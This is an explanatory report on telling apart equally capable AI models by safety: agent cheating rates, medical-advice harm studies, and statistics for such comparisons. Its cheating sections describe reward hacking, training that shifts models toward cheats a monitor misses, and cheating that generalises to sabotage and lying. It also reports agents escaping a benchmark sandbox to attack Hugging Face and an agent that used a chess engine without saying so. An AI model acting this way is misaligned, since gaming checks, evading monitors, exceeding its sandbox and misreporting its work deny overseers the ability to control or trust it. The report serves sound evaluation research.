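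Chance could explain the gaps in the other two pairs. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, or 3.3 points either way. The margin for a rate *p* grows roughly with √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which suggests about 4.5 points for Neon and 1.5 for Astra. The margin for the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins:

- Astra and Neon: √(1.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 4.7, less than the gap of 7.2 points
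- Opus 5.5 and Neon: √(3.3² + 4.5²) ≈ 5.6, more than the gap of 3.9 points

A similar estimate for Sol and Opus 5.5 gives a margin of 3.7 points, compared with a gap of 3.0.

Neon also closely matches Anthropic's models at programming. It scores 59 on the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, and both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 score 58. Each model ran in its own developer's agent software, so the scores reflect that software as well as the models.

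Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.7 a score of 1638 on a test of office work in October, between Gemini 4 Carbon's 1609 and the 1700 that Neon reached in November. Yet Grok cheated in 50.9% of runs, while no Gemini 4 model in Gray Swan's test exceeded 19.5%. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the models' similar scores come from a single test that makes up only 15% of the Intelligence Index.

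Cheating may also distort the capability scores. More than half of the Intelligence Index comes from tasks that models carry out as agents, so a model that fools some of the scorers will look more capable than it is. Artificial Analysis includes safeguards against this in the index, such as a coding benchmark graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. But if two models have equal scores, the one that cheats more may be weaker.

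### How training by reward can teach cheating

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it more reward. If a scorer accepts a cheat, training reinforces the cheat just as it would an honest solution. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment with four training setups, each with a weakness that a model could exploit. The models consistently learned to exploit these weaknesses as they improved, although nobody had told them to cheat.

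Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard task passes 30% of the time and a cheat passes 90% of the time. With one point for each pass, cheating earns 0.9 points on average and honesty 0.3, so training favors cheating. A developer can add a monitor that catches a share *d* of the cheats and gives each of those −1 point. Cheating then earns

0.9(1 − *d*) − *d* = 0.9 − 1.9*d*,

which is less than 0.3 once *d* exceeds about 32%.

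But a monitor may miss some kinds of cheating. If it catches 80% of obvious cheats but only 10% of subtle ones, the average reward is −0.62 for an obvious cheat and 0.71 for a subtle one. Training will then replace obvious cheating with subtle cheating, and the problem will seem nearly gone from the monitor's results. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns of this effect.

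One proposed method lets the model learn from the cheats that a monitor detects, but confines what it learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In experiments, this could prevent even cheats that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

On this account, cheating rates differ for two reasons. Developers use different tasks, scorers and monitors, so equally capable models may have had different opportunities to learn to cheat. A more capable model also has less to gain from cheating, because its honest attempts pass more often. The second reason may explain part of Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate, but it cannot explain much of the gap between Astra and Neon. Developers can also lower the rate between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and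 Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though improvements in ability may have contributed to the drop.

### Whether cheating leads to other misconduct

Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. If this happens in commercial models, a high cheating rate is a warning of such misconduct as well as of sloppy work.

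In earlier research described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imaginary criminals, although the training had not rewarded either.

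Strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. Perhaps a model that earns rewards by breaking an explicit rule learns to disregard rules in general. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehavior, but because the researchers supplied the hints, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found a similar effect with a different kind of training. Models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating became more willing to cheat when it meant doing serious harm and evading oversight. This may be partly because some models suspected the situation was a test.

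Cheating has also caused harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. The incident shows how far agents may go to raise a score, though it does not show that earlier cheating in training caused the behavior.

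### Rankings on other tests

If cheating were part of a general tendency to misbehave, models that cheat often should also do badly on other safety tests. The tracker's evidence is mixed. Gray Swan measured how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeded. Astra did best, with 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons, followed by Sol with 2.3% and 3.3% and Neon with 5.7% and 6.2%. The three models rank in the same order for cheating, but they come from only two companies, and their weapons scores may depend on filters that have no effect on cheating.

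The models rank differently on resistance to indirect prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might therefore prefer a Gemini model, while one whose agent works unsupervised on shared files might prefer Astra.

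Two of the tracker's other tests measure sycophancy and dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests, such as a chatbot that pressures people to keep talking. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, where lower is better. The tests have different items, so these scores do not mean that Hydrogen uses dark patterns more readily than it flatters people. One model's scores also cannot show whether models rank similarly on cheating and sycophancy.

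Scores for different kinds of unacceptable behavior may not agree closely. syco-bench, a set of four sycophancy tests, found large differences between models on each test but only weak relationships between the tests. Either sycophancy has several largely separate parts or some of the tests measure it badly. In both cases, there is little reason to expect a score for deleting other people's files to predict how a model responds to a user's bad idea.

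### When the rules are unclear

An agent may also take a shortcut because it has misunderstood the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. In all 20 games, the model used a chess engine available on the computer and did not mention this in its final report. It won 19 games and drew one, but those results measured the engine's strength.

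Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. Astra read the definition and played five more games without using the engine. This suggests that it had treated the engine as part of its ability, which is a reasonable assumption for a model trained with tools. Its failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse, because anyone reading the report would have thought it had played unaided.

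A fair test need not spell out every rule, because people who give an agent a task rarely list everything it must not do. A colleague would know not to delete another team's files, even if nobody said so. Faisal quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, who told TechCrunch, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

MIRI reports that agents sometimes cheat after being told not to, even while mentioning the instruction in their written reasoning. In experiments with older models, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that small changes to the prompt could considerably change how often models cheated. A developer could therefore lower a model's measured cheating rate by training it on the right wording, without making it more honest elsewhere.

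### How far to trust the rates

With only 25 scenarios, a model's cheating rate depends heavily on which scenarios are included. A single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its rate. Neon's 8.0% could come from two such scenarios or from occasional cheating in many, and a buyer would want to know which. If it came from two, leaving out one would lower the rate to about 4.2%.

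Repeating the runs does not solve this problem. If *B* is the variance of the true cheating rate between scenarios, *W* the average variance between runs of the same scenario, and *n* the number of runs for each of *S* scenarios, the variance of the overall rate is

(*B* + *W*/*n*)/*S*.

More runs reduce only the part that depends on *W*. Reducing the part that depends on *B* requires more scenarios.

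Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes a low cheating rate more convincing, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases counted as cheating really were, which is a concern after Hoang's chess experiment. The company publishes its results for each model and environment, so readers can at least see where a model was counted as cheating.

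Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whose models it ranks. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, but it still published a very poor prompt-injection result for an Nvidia model. Its commercial interests are more a reason to seek independent confirmation of the rates than to dismiss them.

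*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or guessing an answer from information stored near the task. A Claude model had the lowest cheating rate, 0%. This offers some support for Gray Swan's finding that capable agents need not cheat much, although the two benchmarks cover different models and tasks.

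Both benchmarks may understate cheating if models behave better when a task looks like a test. *Your AIs don't do what you want* avoids this problem by collecting more than three thousand examples from real use, ranging from minor annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. But nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed honestly in the same period, so the collection cannot be used to calculate a cheating rate or to decide which of two equally capable models a company should trust.

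## Medical advice: exam scores, harmful recommendations and real patients

Many models now have nearly perfect scores on medical exams, so these scores are little help in judging which model gives the safest advice. The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, where a passing score is about 60%. Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, lists nine models from OpenAI and Google with scores between 96.0% and 96.5%. With the 2,000 questions Vals AI used, chance can move such a score by almost a point either way, so the order of the nine means little. One of them, o4-mini, gave wrong answers to three quarters of the SimpleQA questions. Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because almost all of them score over 95%.

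Vals AI also had GPT-4o add racial stereotypes to the questions without changing the right answers. One altered question described a Black patient as seeming hostile and distrustful of doctors. OpenAI's o1, which has the highest score on the leaderboard, was one of two models that did significantly worse with the stereotypes for all five racial groups. But Vals AI didn't test a version with harmless extra text, so some of the drop may be due to the added text rather than the stereotypes.

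### How physicians graded harm

An exam question has one right answer, but a patient may need several tests, a drug and a warning about when to come back. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The researchers chose 100 cases from 16,399 consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and wrote ten variants of every case, changing details that should not affect the advice. The current version, from July 2026, focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

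For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean a doctor should recommend the action, and ratings of 1 to 3 mean a doctor should not. The further a rating is from the middle, the more harm a mistake could cause. Leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error of omission, and recommending an action rated 1 is a severe error of commission. Harm counted as moderate at most unless all three physicians considered it severe.

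Another language model then checked which of the listed actions each answer contained. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models are much less reliable when they have to judge quality from scratch. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes scoring medical answers with a panel of models, cites research in which models' absolute scores hardly agreed (0.04 on a similar scale).

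### Harm from missing advice

Following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences between them. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. These rates come from a chosen set of slightly puzzling outpatient cases and do not estimate how often patients are harmed in practice.

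More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. On a trivia question, silence costs the user little, but a doctor who relies on a model may not notice that it has left out an urgent test. Counting recommendations would also understate the problem, so Wu and colleagues gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one and a moderate error eight times the weight. Suppose that a patient needs seven things done, and that leaving them out would risk severe harm in one case, moderate harm in two and mild harm in four. A model that recommends everything except the most important action covers six of the seven, or 86%. Its weighted coverage is only

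(2 × 8 + 4 × 1)/(24 + 2 × 8 + 4 × 1) = 20/44 ≈ 45%.

In the study's main score, the model would get zero for this case, as it would for any case with a severe error.

Some omissions may reflect short answers. With a prompt that encouraged complete advice, the general models did better, although the clinical tools did worse. The grader may also have overcounted omissions, because it could treat advice as missing when a model only implied it. A model could try to avoid omissions by recommending every available test. The scoring penalizes harmful recommendations and very long answers, but the physicians rated only harm to the patient, so an expensive, unnecessary test lowers a model's score very little.

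### What exam scores predict about safety

Wu and colleagues compared the models' severe-harm rates with their scores on six other benchmarks. Across all the models, those with higher scores did less harm. But among the top half of models on each benchmark, the score barely predicted harm. This is partly a statistical effect, since small differences between high scores are mostly noise, but it still matters to a hospital, which is likely to be choosing from the top half.

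Other research has also found that benchmarks predict clinical performance only moderately well. Across 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and clinical performance was 0.59, and MedQA was the most predictive benchmark. A correlation of that size leaves about 65% of the variation in clinical performance unexplained (1 − 0.59² ≈ 0.65).

The same figure gives a rough idea of how much equally accurate models differ. If the relationship is approximately linear and the correlation is *r*, then

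spread among models with the same score = √(1 − *r*²) × spread among all models.

With *r* = 0.59, the factor is about 0.81. If the clinical scores of all models had a standard deviation of 10 points, the clinical scores of models with identical benchmark scores would still have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it would be more than 4 points.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from the 702 evaluations rather than the models. The evaluations used different tasks and graders, which adds noise and lowers the correlation. They also measured clinical performance in general, not only the avoidance of harm. Wu and colleagues did not select pairs of models with matching exam scores, and they describe the attribution of severe harm as inherently noisy. Their results make it likely that equally accurate models differ in safety, but do not show by how much.

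### Members of the public with a chatbot

In these tests, a model receives a full description of the case, whereas a worried person at home has to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what difference this makes in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a study led from Oxford. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

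The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use their usual methods, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a person | Chose the right course of action, alone |
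|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which did not use a chatbot, did just as well at choosing a course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Even so, it named one in no more than about 48% of cases.

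### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they worked alone but in 69% of their conversations with people, partly because people left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later.

The models made mistakes of their own. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia," which had little to do with the problem. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

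An even larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. People then listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Listing fewer conditions also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident."

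Exam scores did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Exam scores can also be misleadingly low. Command R+ scored 2.65% on the Vals AI leaderboard, far worse than guessing, apparently because it often left out the letter of its chosen option.

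Using a language model to play the patient did not reproduce the problem either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their success in a given scenario did not predict how often real people did so in the same scenario.

### When changing the model may not help

Wu and colleagues gave every model the same written cases, so differences between the models and tools themselves explain the more than eightfold range in severe harm. In Bean and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing a course of action when tested alone, but people who used GPT-4o did not choose significantly better than people who used Llama 3 or no model. If patients leave out the same symptoms whichever chatbot they use, a health service that replaces its model may see little improvement. The service should check what patients told the model and what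 they did with the answer before blaming the model for a failure.

With 600 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed a five-point difference between models, and it included only three models, all from 2024. The participants were acting out a scenario for a small payment. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well.

Doctors also fail to use some of a model's good advice, even with a newer model. In a randomized trial, Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write treatment plans for six cases each. They could use GPT-5.4 for two cases, any tool they liked for another two, and only conventional references for the rest. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who had it still scored below the leading models alone. Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 typically sent it a single message and often left its valuable recommendations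 out of their plans. The researchers calculate that plans including those recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the model's.

AI therefore helped the physicians but not the public. This may be because GPT-5.4 gives more usable advice than the 2024 models, or because physicians recognize good advice better than the public does, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model might reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms before answering, and the second by giving a single clear recommendation, but a model with a higher exam score would not necessarily do either.

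### Mental-health support

GPT-5.1 scored 96.4% on MedQA, the second-highest score on the leaderboard, but its results were uneven on the mental-health benchmark that Xiong and colleagues released in March 2026. Besides knowledge and privacy, the benchmark tests how a model treats someone in distress. For example, a model has to recognize signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, rate the danger on a five-level clinical scale, and move from ordinary support to urging immediate help when necessary.

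The benchmark covered six general models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2) and six specialized ones. The general models did well on many tasks but agreed too readily with users and did poorly on professional ethics. The specialized models handled conversations reasonably well but were weaker on medical knowledge and on situations involving risk. A clinic could therefore make its service less safe by replacing a general model with one designed for therapy. Language models graded some of the answers. One of these graders, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as two of the models tested.

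### Correct answers that were still unsafe

A model can point a patient to the right care and give dangerous advice in the same response. Yesil (2026), in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*, reports on a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* about caregivers' questions on children's vision problems and ADHD. The researchers screened ten model families and kept the four best models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. Two clinicians then graded the responses without knowing which model had written each one.

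In the first round of grading, 477 of 480 responses directed the caregiver to the right care, but eight had a critical safety failure. At least five of those eight must have directed the caregiver correctly, since only three responses did not. The study looked for risks such as agreeing with a parent's plan to change a child's ADHD medication.

In a second round with more complex scenarios, 13 of 360 responses were unsafe. These included nine of the 120 responses to prompts designed to invite risky advice (7.5%) and four of the other 240 (1.7%). Chatbots may do worse with ordinary patients' questions. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients unsafe.

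The pediatric study could not establish which of the four models was safest. Each model gave only about 120 responses in the first round, and all eight failures in that round came from two groups of similar questions. A few questions could therefore largely determine a model's safety rate, just as a few scenarios could largely determine a model's result in Gray Swan's cheating test.

The type of model is not a reliable guide to safety either. Wu and colleagues found that clinical tools with access to medical sources did the least harm. But Kang (2026) compared five systems on questions from families of children having surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the urethra, and found that OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, gave the most verifiable citations but also had the most answers flagged as severely unsafe. That comparison used only ten questions and dates from April 2025, so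 it is weak evidence about current tools in general, but it does show that an answer with accurate references can still be dangerous.

None of these studies covers the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, which may make fewer such errors. As errors become rarer, evaluators need more questions to find them and to tell models apart. Yesil recommends strict safeguards for known high-risk situations, such as a caregiver who wants to change a child's medication. A health service can add these safeguards without first determining which model is safest.

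## How to show that two equally accurate models differ in use

Few of the researchers so far set out to compare two equally accurate models. In a study planned for that purpose, they would first name the use and set a limit for each harm, then show that the two models match in accuracy. Next, they would run both models on the same realistic inputs and, finally, observe them with real users.

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to draft replies to patients' messages and is choosing between models A and B. Before testing them, it writes down the failure rates it would tolerate. At most one reply in 1,000 may reveal another patient's details, at most one in 100 may omit an urgent warning, and the assistant may refuse at most one ordinary question in 20.

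Fixing the list of harms in advance also guards against false alarms. If the clinic measures ten unrelated harms and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference between two identical models (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Testing each harm at the 0.5% level brings the overall risk back to about 5%.

Ready-made benchmarks will cover only part of the clinic's list. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Because 81% of the benchmarks test only already-defined risks, the clinic's staff should also look for failures that nobody has listed.

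### Showing that the models match

A small test can easily miss a large difference between two models, as the breast-ultrasound models of Lockfisch and colleagues showed. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't prove that two models are equal, though people often treat it as proof.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes a margin δ and accepts the models as matched only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In practice, this means calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy and checking that all of it lies between −δ and δ. (The interval is 90% because the method tests each direction separately at the 5% level.)

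When both models answer the same *n* questions, the precision depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share *d* of the questions, and the accuracies differ by Δ, the standard error of the difference is

√((*d* − Δ²)/*n*).

Suppose that model A scores 85.0% and model B 84.6% on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and that exactly one of them is right on 14% of the questions. The standard error of the difference is 0.34 points, so the interval is 0.4 ± 0.56, or −0.16 to 0.96 points. The models therefore only just match within a margin of one point.

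GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, too few for such a result. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the interval for the difference in accuracy extends 3.7 points either way, even if the two scores are identical. The half-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on that test is therefore not enough to show that their accuracy is close.

A researcher needs about 8.6*d*/δ² questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models match within a margin of δ. With *d* at 14%, that is 12,000 questions for a margin of one point and 3,000 for a margin of two. The clinic can accept the wider margin if a two-point gain in accuracy would not by itself change its choice of model.

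### How many trials a rare harm needs

If a model's true harm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred harmless replies show only that the disclosure rate is probably below 1%. To support its limit of one disclosure in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 replies with none.

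Many safety tests are far smaller. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used 25 prompts for each of ten kinds of harm. A model that passed all 25 prompts for one kind of harm could still fail about 12% of the time on that kind. The models' average scores over all 250 prompts ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, too wide a range to be due to chance, but Contreras did not match the models on accuracy.

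Comparing two rates takes more trials than bounding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials. For rates of 1% and 2%, this comes to about 2,300 per model. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it comes to about 23,500, although the second rate is again twice the first.

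Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because some prompts are hard for every model. Suppose that on 1,100 shared prompts, A fails 11 times and B fails 22 times, including nine prompts that both fail. The difference falls just short of statistical significance if the results are treated as two separate samples. But a paired analysis sets aside the nine shared failures, because they don't show which model is worse. Of the other 15 prompts that caused a failure, A alone failed two and B alone failed 13. If the models were equally safe, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

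Repeating a prompt can catch failures that occur in only some attempts. If a model fails on a prompt in 2% of attempts, one attempt will almost certainly miss the problem, while 50 attempts have a 64% chance of exposing it.

Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent trials. If the clinic runs 100 prompts 30 times each and gets 3,000 harmless replies, it cannot conclude that the harm rate is at most 0.1%. If a certain kind of message always causes a failure, and none of the 100 prompts is of that kind, such messages could still make up as much as 3% of all messages. As with Gray Swan's cheating scenarios, adding new prompts is usually more useful than repeating old ones.

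### From test prompts to everyday use

Both models should run as they would in the clinic, with the same patient records, tools and length limits, and each with the instructions and filters it would have after purchase. Realistic details matter because, when Karvonen and Marks added them to hiring prompts, they found bias that short, artificial prompts had failed to trigger. The best inputs are a random sample of real messages that patients have agreed to share, plus difficult cases.

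Difficult cases produce failures quickly, but they distort the overall failure rate unless the researcher corrects for how common each kind is in real use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of each type of harmful request that a model answers by that type's share of real requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. The model would therefore answer roughly 1.1 harmful requests about self-harm and 6.9 hateful ones per 100,000 real requests. This estimate assumes that real harmful requests are as easy to recognize as the test prompts, which is doubtful.

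The correction can reveal a difference between models with the same test score. Suppose that model A refuses 99% of self-harm requests and 91% of hateful ones, while model B refuses 91% and 99%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both refuse 95%. With WildChat's mix of requests, A would answer about 13 harmful requests per 100,000 and B about 6. But B would answer 4.5 self-harm requests per 100,000 and A only 0.5, so A is the better choice if answering a self-harm request is more than 2.8 times as bad as answering a hateful one.

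The next step is to test the models with people. Bean and colleagues found that neither a model's results when tested alone nor its conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people did with its help. The clinic would therefore give some staff and patients drafts from A and others drafts from B, then check what they did as a result.

After release, the clinic should keep assigning patients to the models at random and count incidents. OpenAI randomized users in its test of the GPT-4o update, but it measured how much they liked the model, not whether it harmed them. The clinic should compare incidents per message, because raw totals can mislead. If A causes 12 incidents in 400,000 messages and B causes 15 in 900,000, B has more incidents but a lower rate (1.7 per 100,000 against 3.0). With so few incidents, chance could still explain the difference. Staff should also review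 a random sample of replies, because patients cannot report a missing warning if they don't know they needed it.

### Separating the model from its filters

If the two products differ, the cause may be the model, its filters or its system prompt. To separate them, a researcher can combine each model with each filter and run the same harmful requests through every combination. The table shows invented results for the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

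| | A's filter | B's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Model B | 1.5% | 8.0% |

As sold, product A answers 2.0% of the requests and product B answers 8.0%. This difference comes from A's filter rather than its model. The filter lowers the rate by 7.0 points for model A and 6.5 points for model B, and when both models use it, model A does slightly worse than model B. The company selling B could remove the gap with a better filter, and switching to model A would not help.

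Adding each company's system prompt doubles the number of combinations to eight. Running all eight is better than changing one part at a time, because a filter may work especially well with the model its developer designed it for. The study should also include harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

Outsiders can rarely do all this, because companies that sell closed models do not usually let customers remove the filters or use those filters with another model. A customer can add the same open-source filter to both products, but the companies' own filters will still affect the results. CAISI's comparison of the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and the American models also did not separate the models from their filters.

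### Do safety scores only restate capability?

One could object that this effort is unnecessary because, if safety tests mostly measure general capability, two equally capable models should have nearly the same safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives this objection its best support. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MedQA, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models varied most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety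 benchmark, adjusted so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

The table gives some of their results. The correlation for calibration is with accuracy on MMLU. The last column estimates how much of the spread in safety scores would remain among equally capable models, using the rule √(1 − *r*²) applied earlier to medical benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation | Spread remaining |
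|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is morally acceptable | 0.82 | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 58% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 | 94% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 96% |
| Calibration error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.20 | 98% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | 87% |
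| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 74% |

The objection is right about some benchmarks. A model needs knowledge to recognize a moral problem or a misconception, so scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA largely rose with capability. GPQA scores did too, with a correlation of 0.78, although researchers had used the benchmark to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Scores on the bias tests were barely correlated with capability, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

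A small change in a test can determine whether its scores rise or fall with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that omit the fact needed to answer them, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and another set that includes the fact. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the first set and 0.77 for the second, which mostly tests reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results on the second set as a measure of safety.

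Even where the correlations are high, matched models can still differ. On TruthfulQA, more than half of the spread in scores would remain, although some of that is noise. The correlations also come from models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and capability predicts more across that range than among the similar models a buyer is likely to compare. Wu and colleagues saw this in medicine, where benchmark scores barely predicted severe harm among the better half of the models.

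At least one of the patterns in the 2024 results has since changed. GPT-5 was both more capable and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine measures of trust, such as privacy, fairness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). The overall safety score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rose by 14 points from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but by only three more from 4 to 27 billion.

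Privacy was almost unrelated to most of the other measures, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13. In five of seven model families, privacy scores fell by at least two points from one generation to the next. The largest drop, almost 22 points, is less informative because it compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 mini, a smaller product. But Google's closely related Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B differed by only about one point, so the privacy score does not vary purely at random.

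Deniz and colleagues also report that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6 on misleadingly reworded language tasks, compared with 56.9 for the original model. They attribute the drop to the training method. However, such tasks usually have two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score far above 2.6. Reasoning models write at length before answering, and the study limited every response to 2,048 tokens, so some responses may have ended before the model gave an answer.

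### One score or nine

In the same study, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied at 80.0 overall, but their scores on individual measures were very different.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, equal weights | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 73.6 | 98.5 |
| Privacy | 69.6 | 78.7 |
| Fairness | 79.0 | 62.7 |
| Rank with healthcare weights | 5th | 1st |
| Rank with customer-service weights | 3rd | 6th |

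Deniz and colleagues ranked the top 15 models under six sets of weights, each for a different kind of use. GPT-4o's rank varied the most, from first with weights for open research to 14th with weights for coding assistants. The average model moved 6.2 places between its best and worst rank, and GPT-5 mini moved only two. On average, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of the pairs of models.

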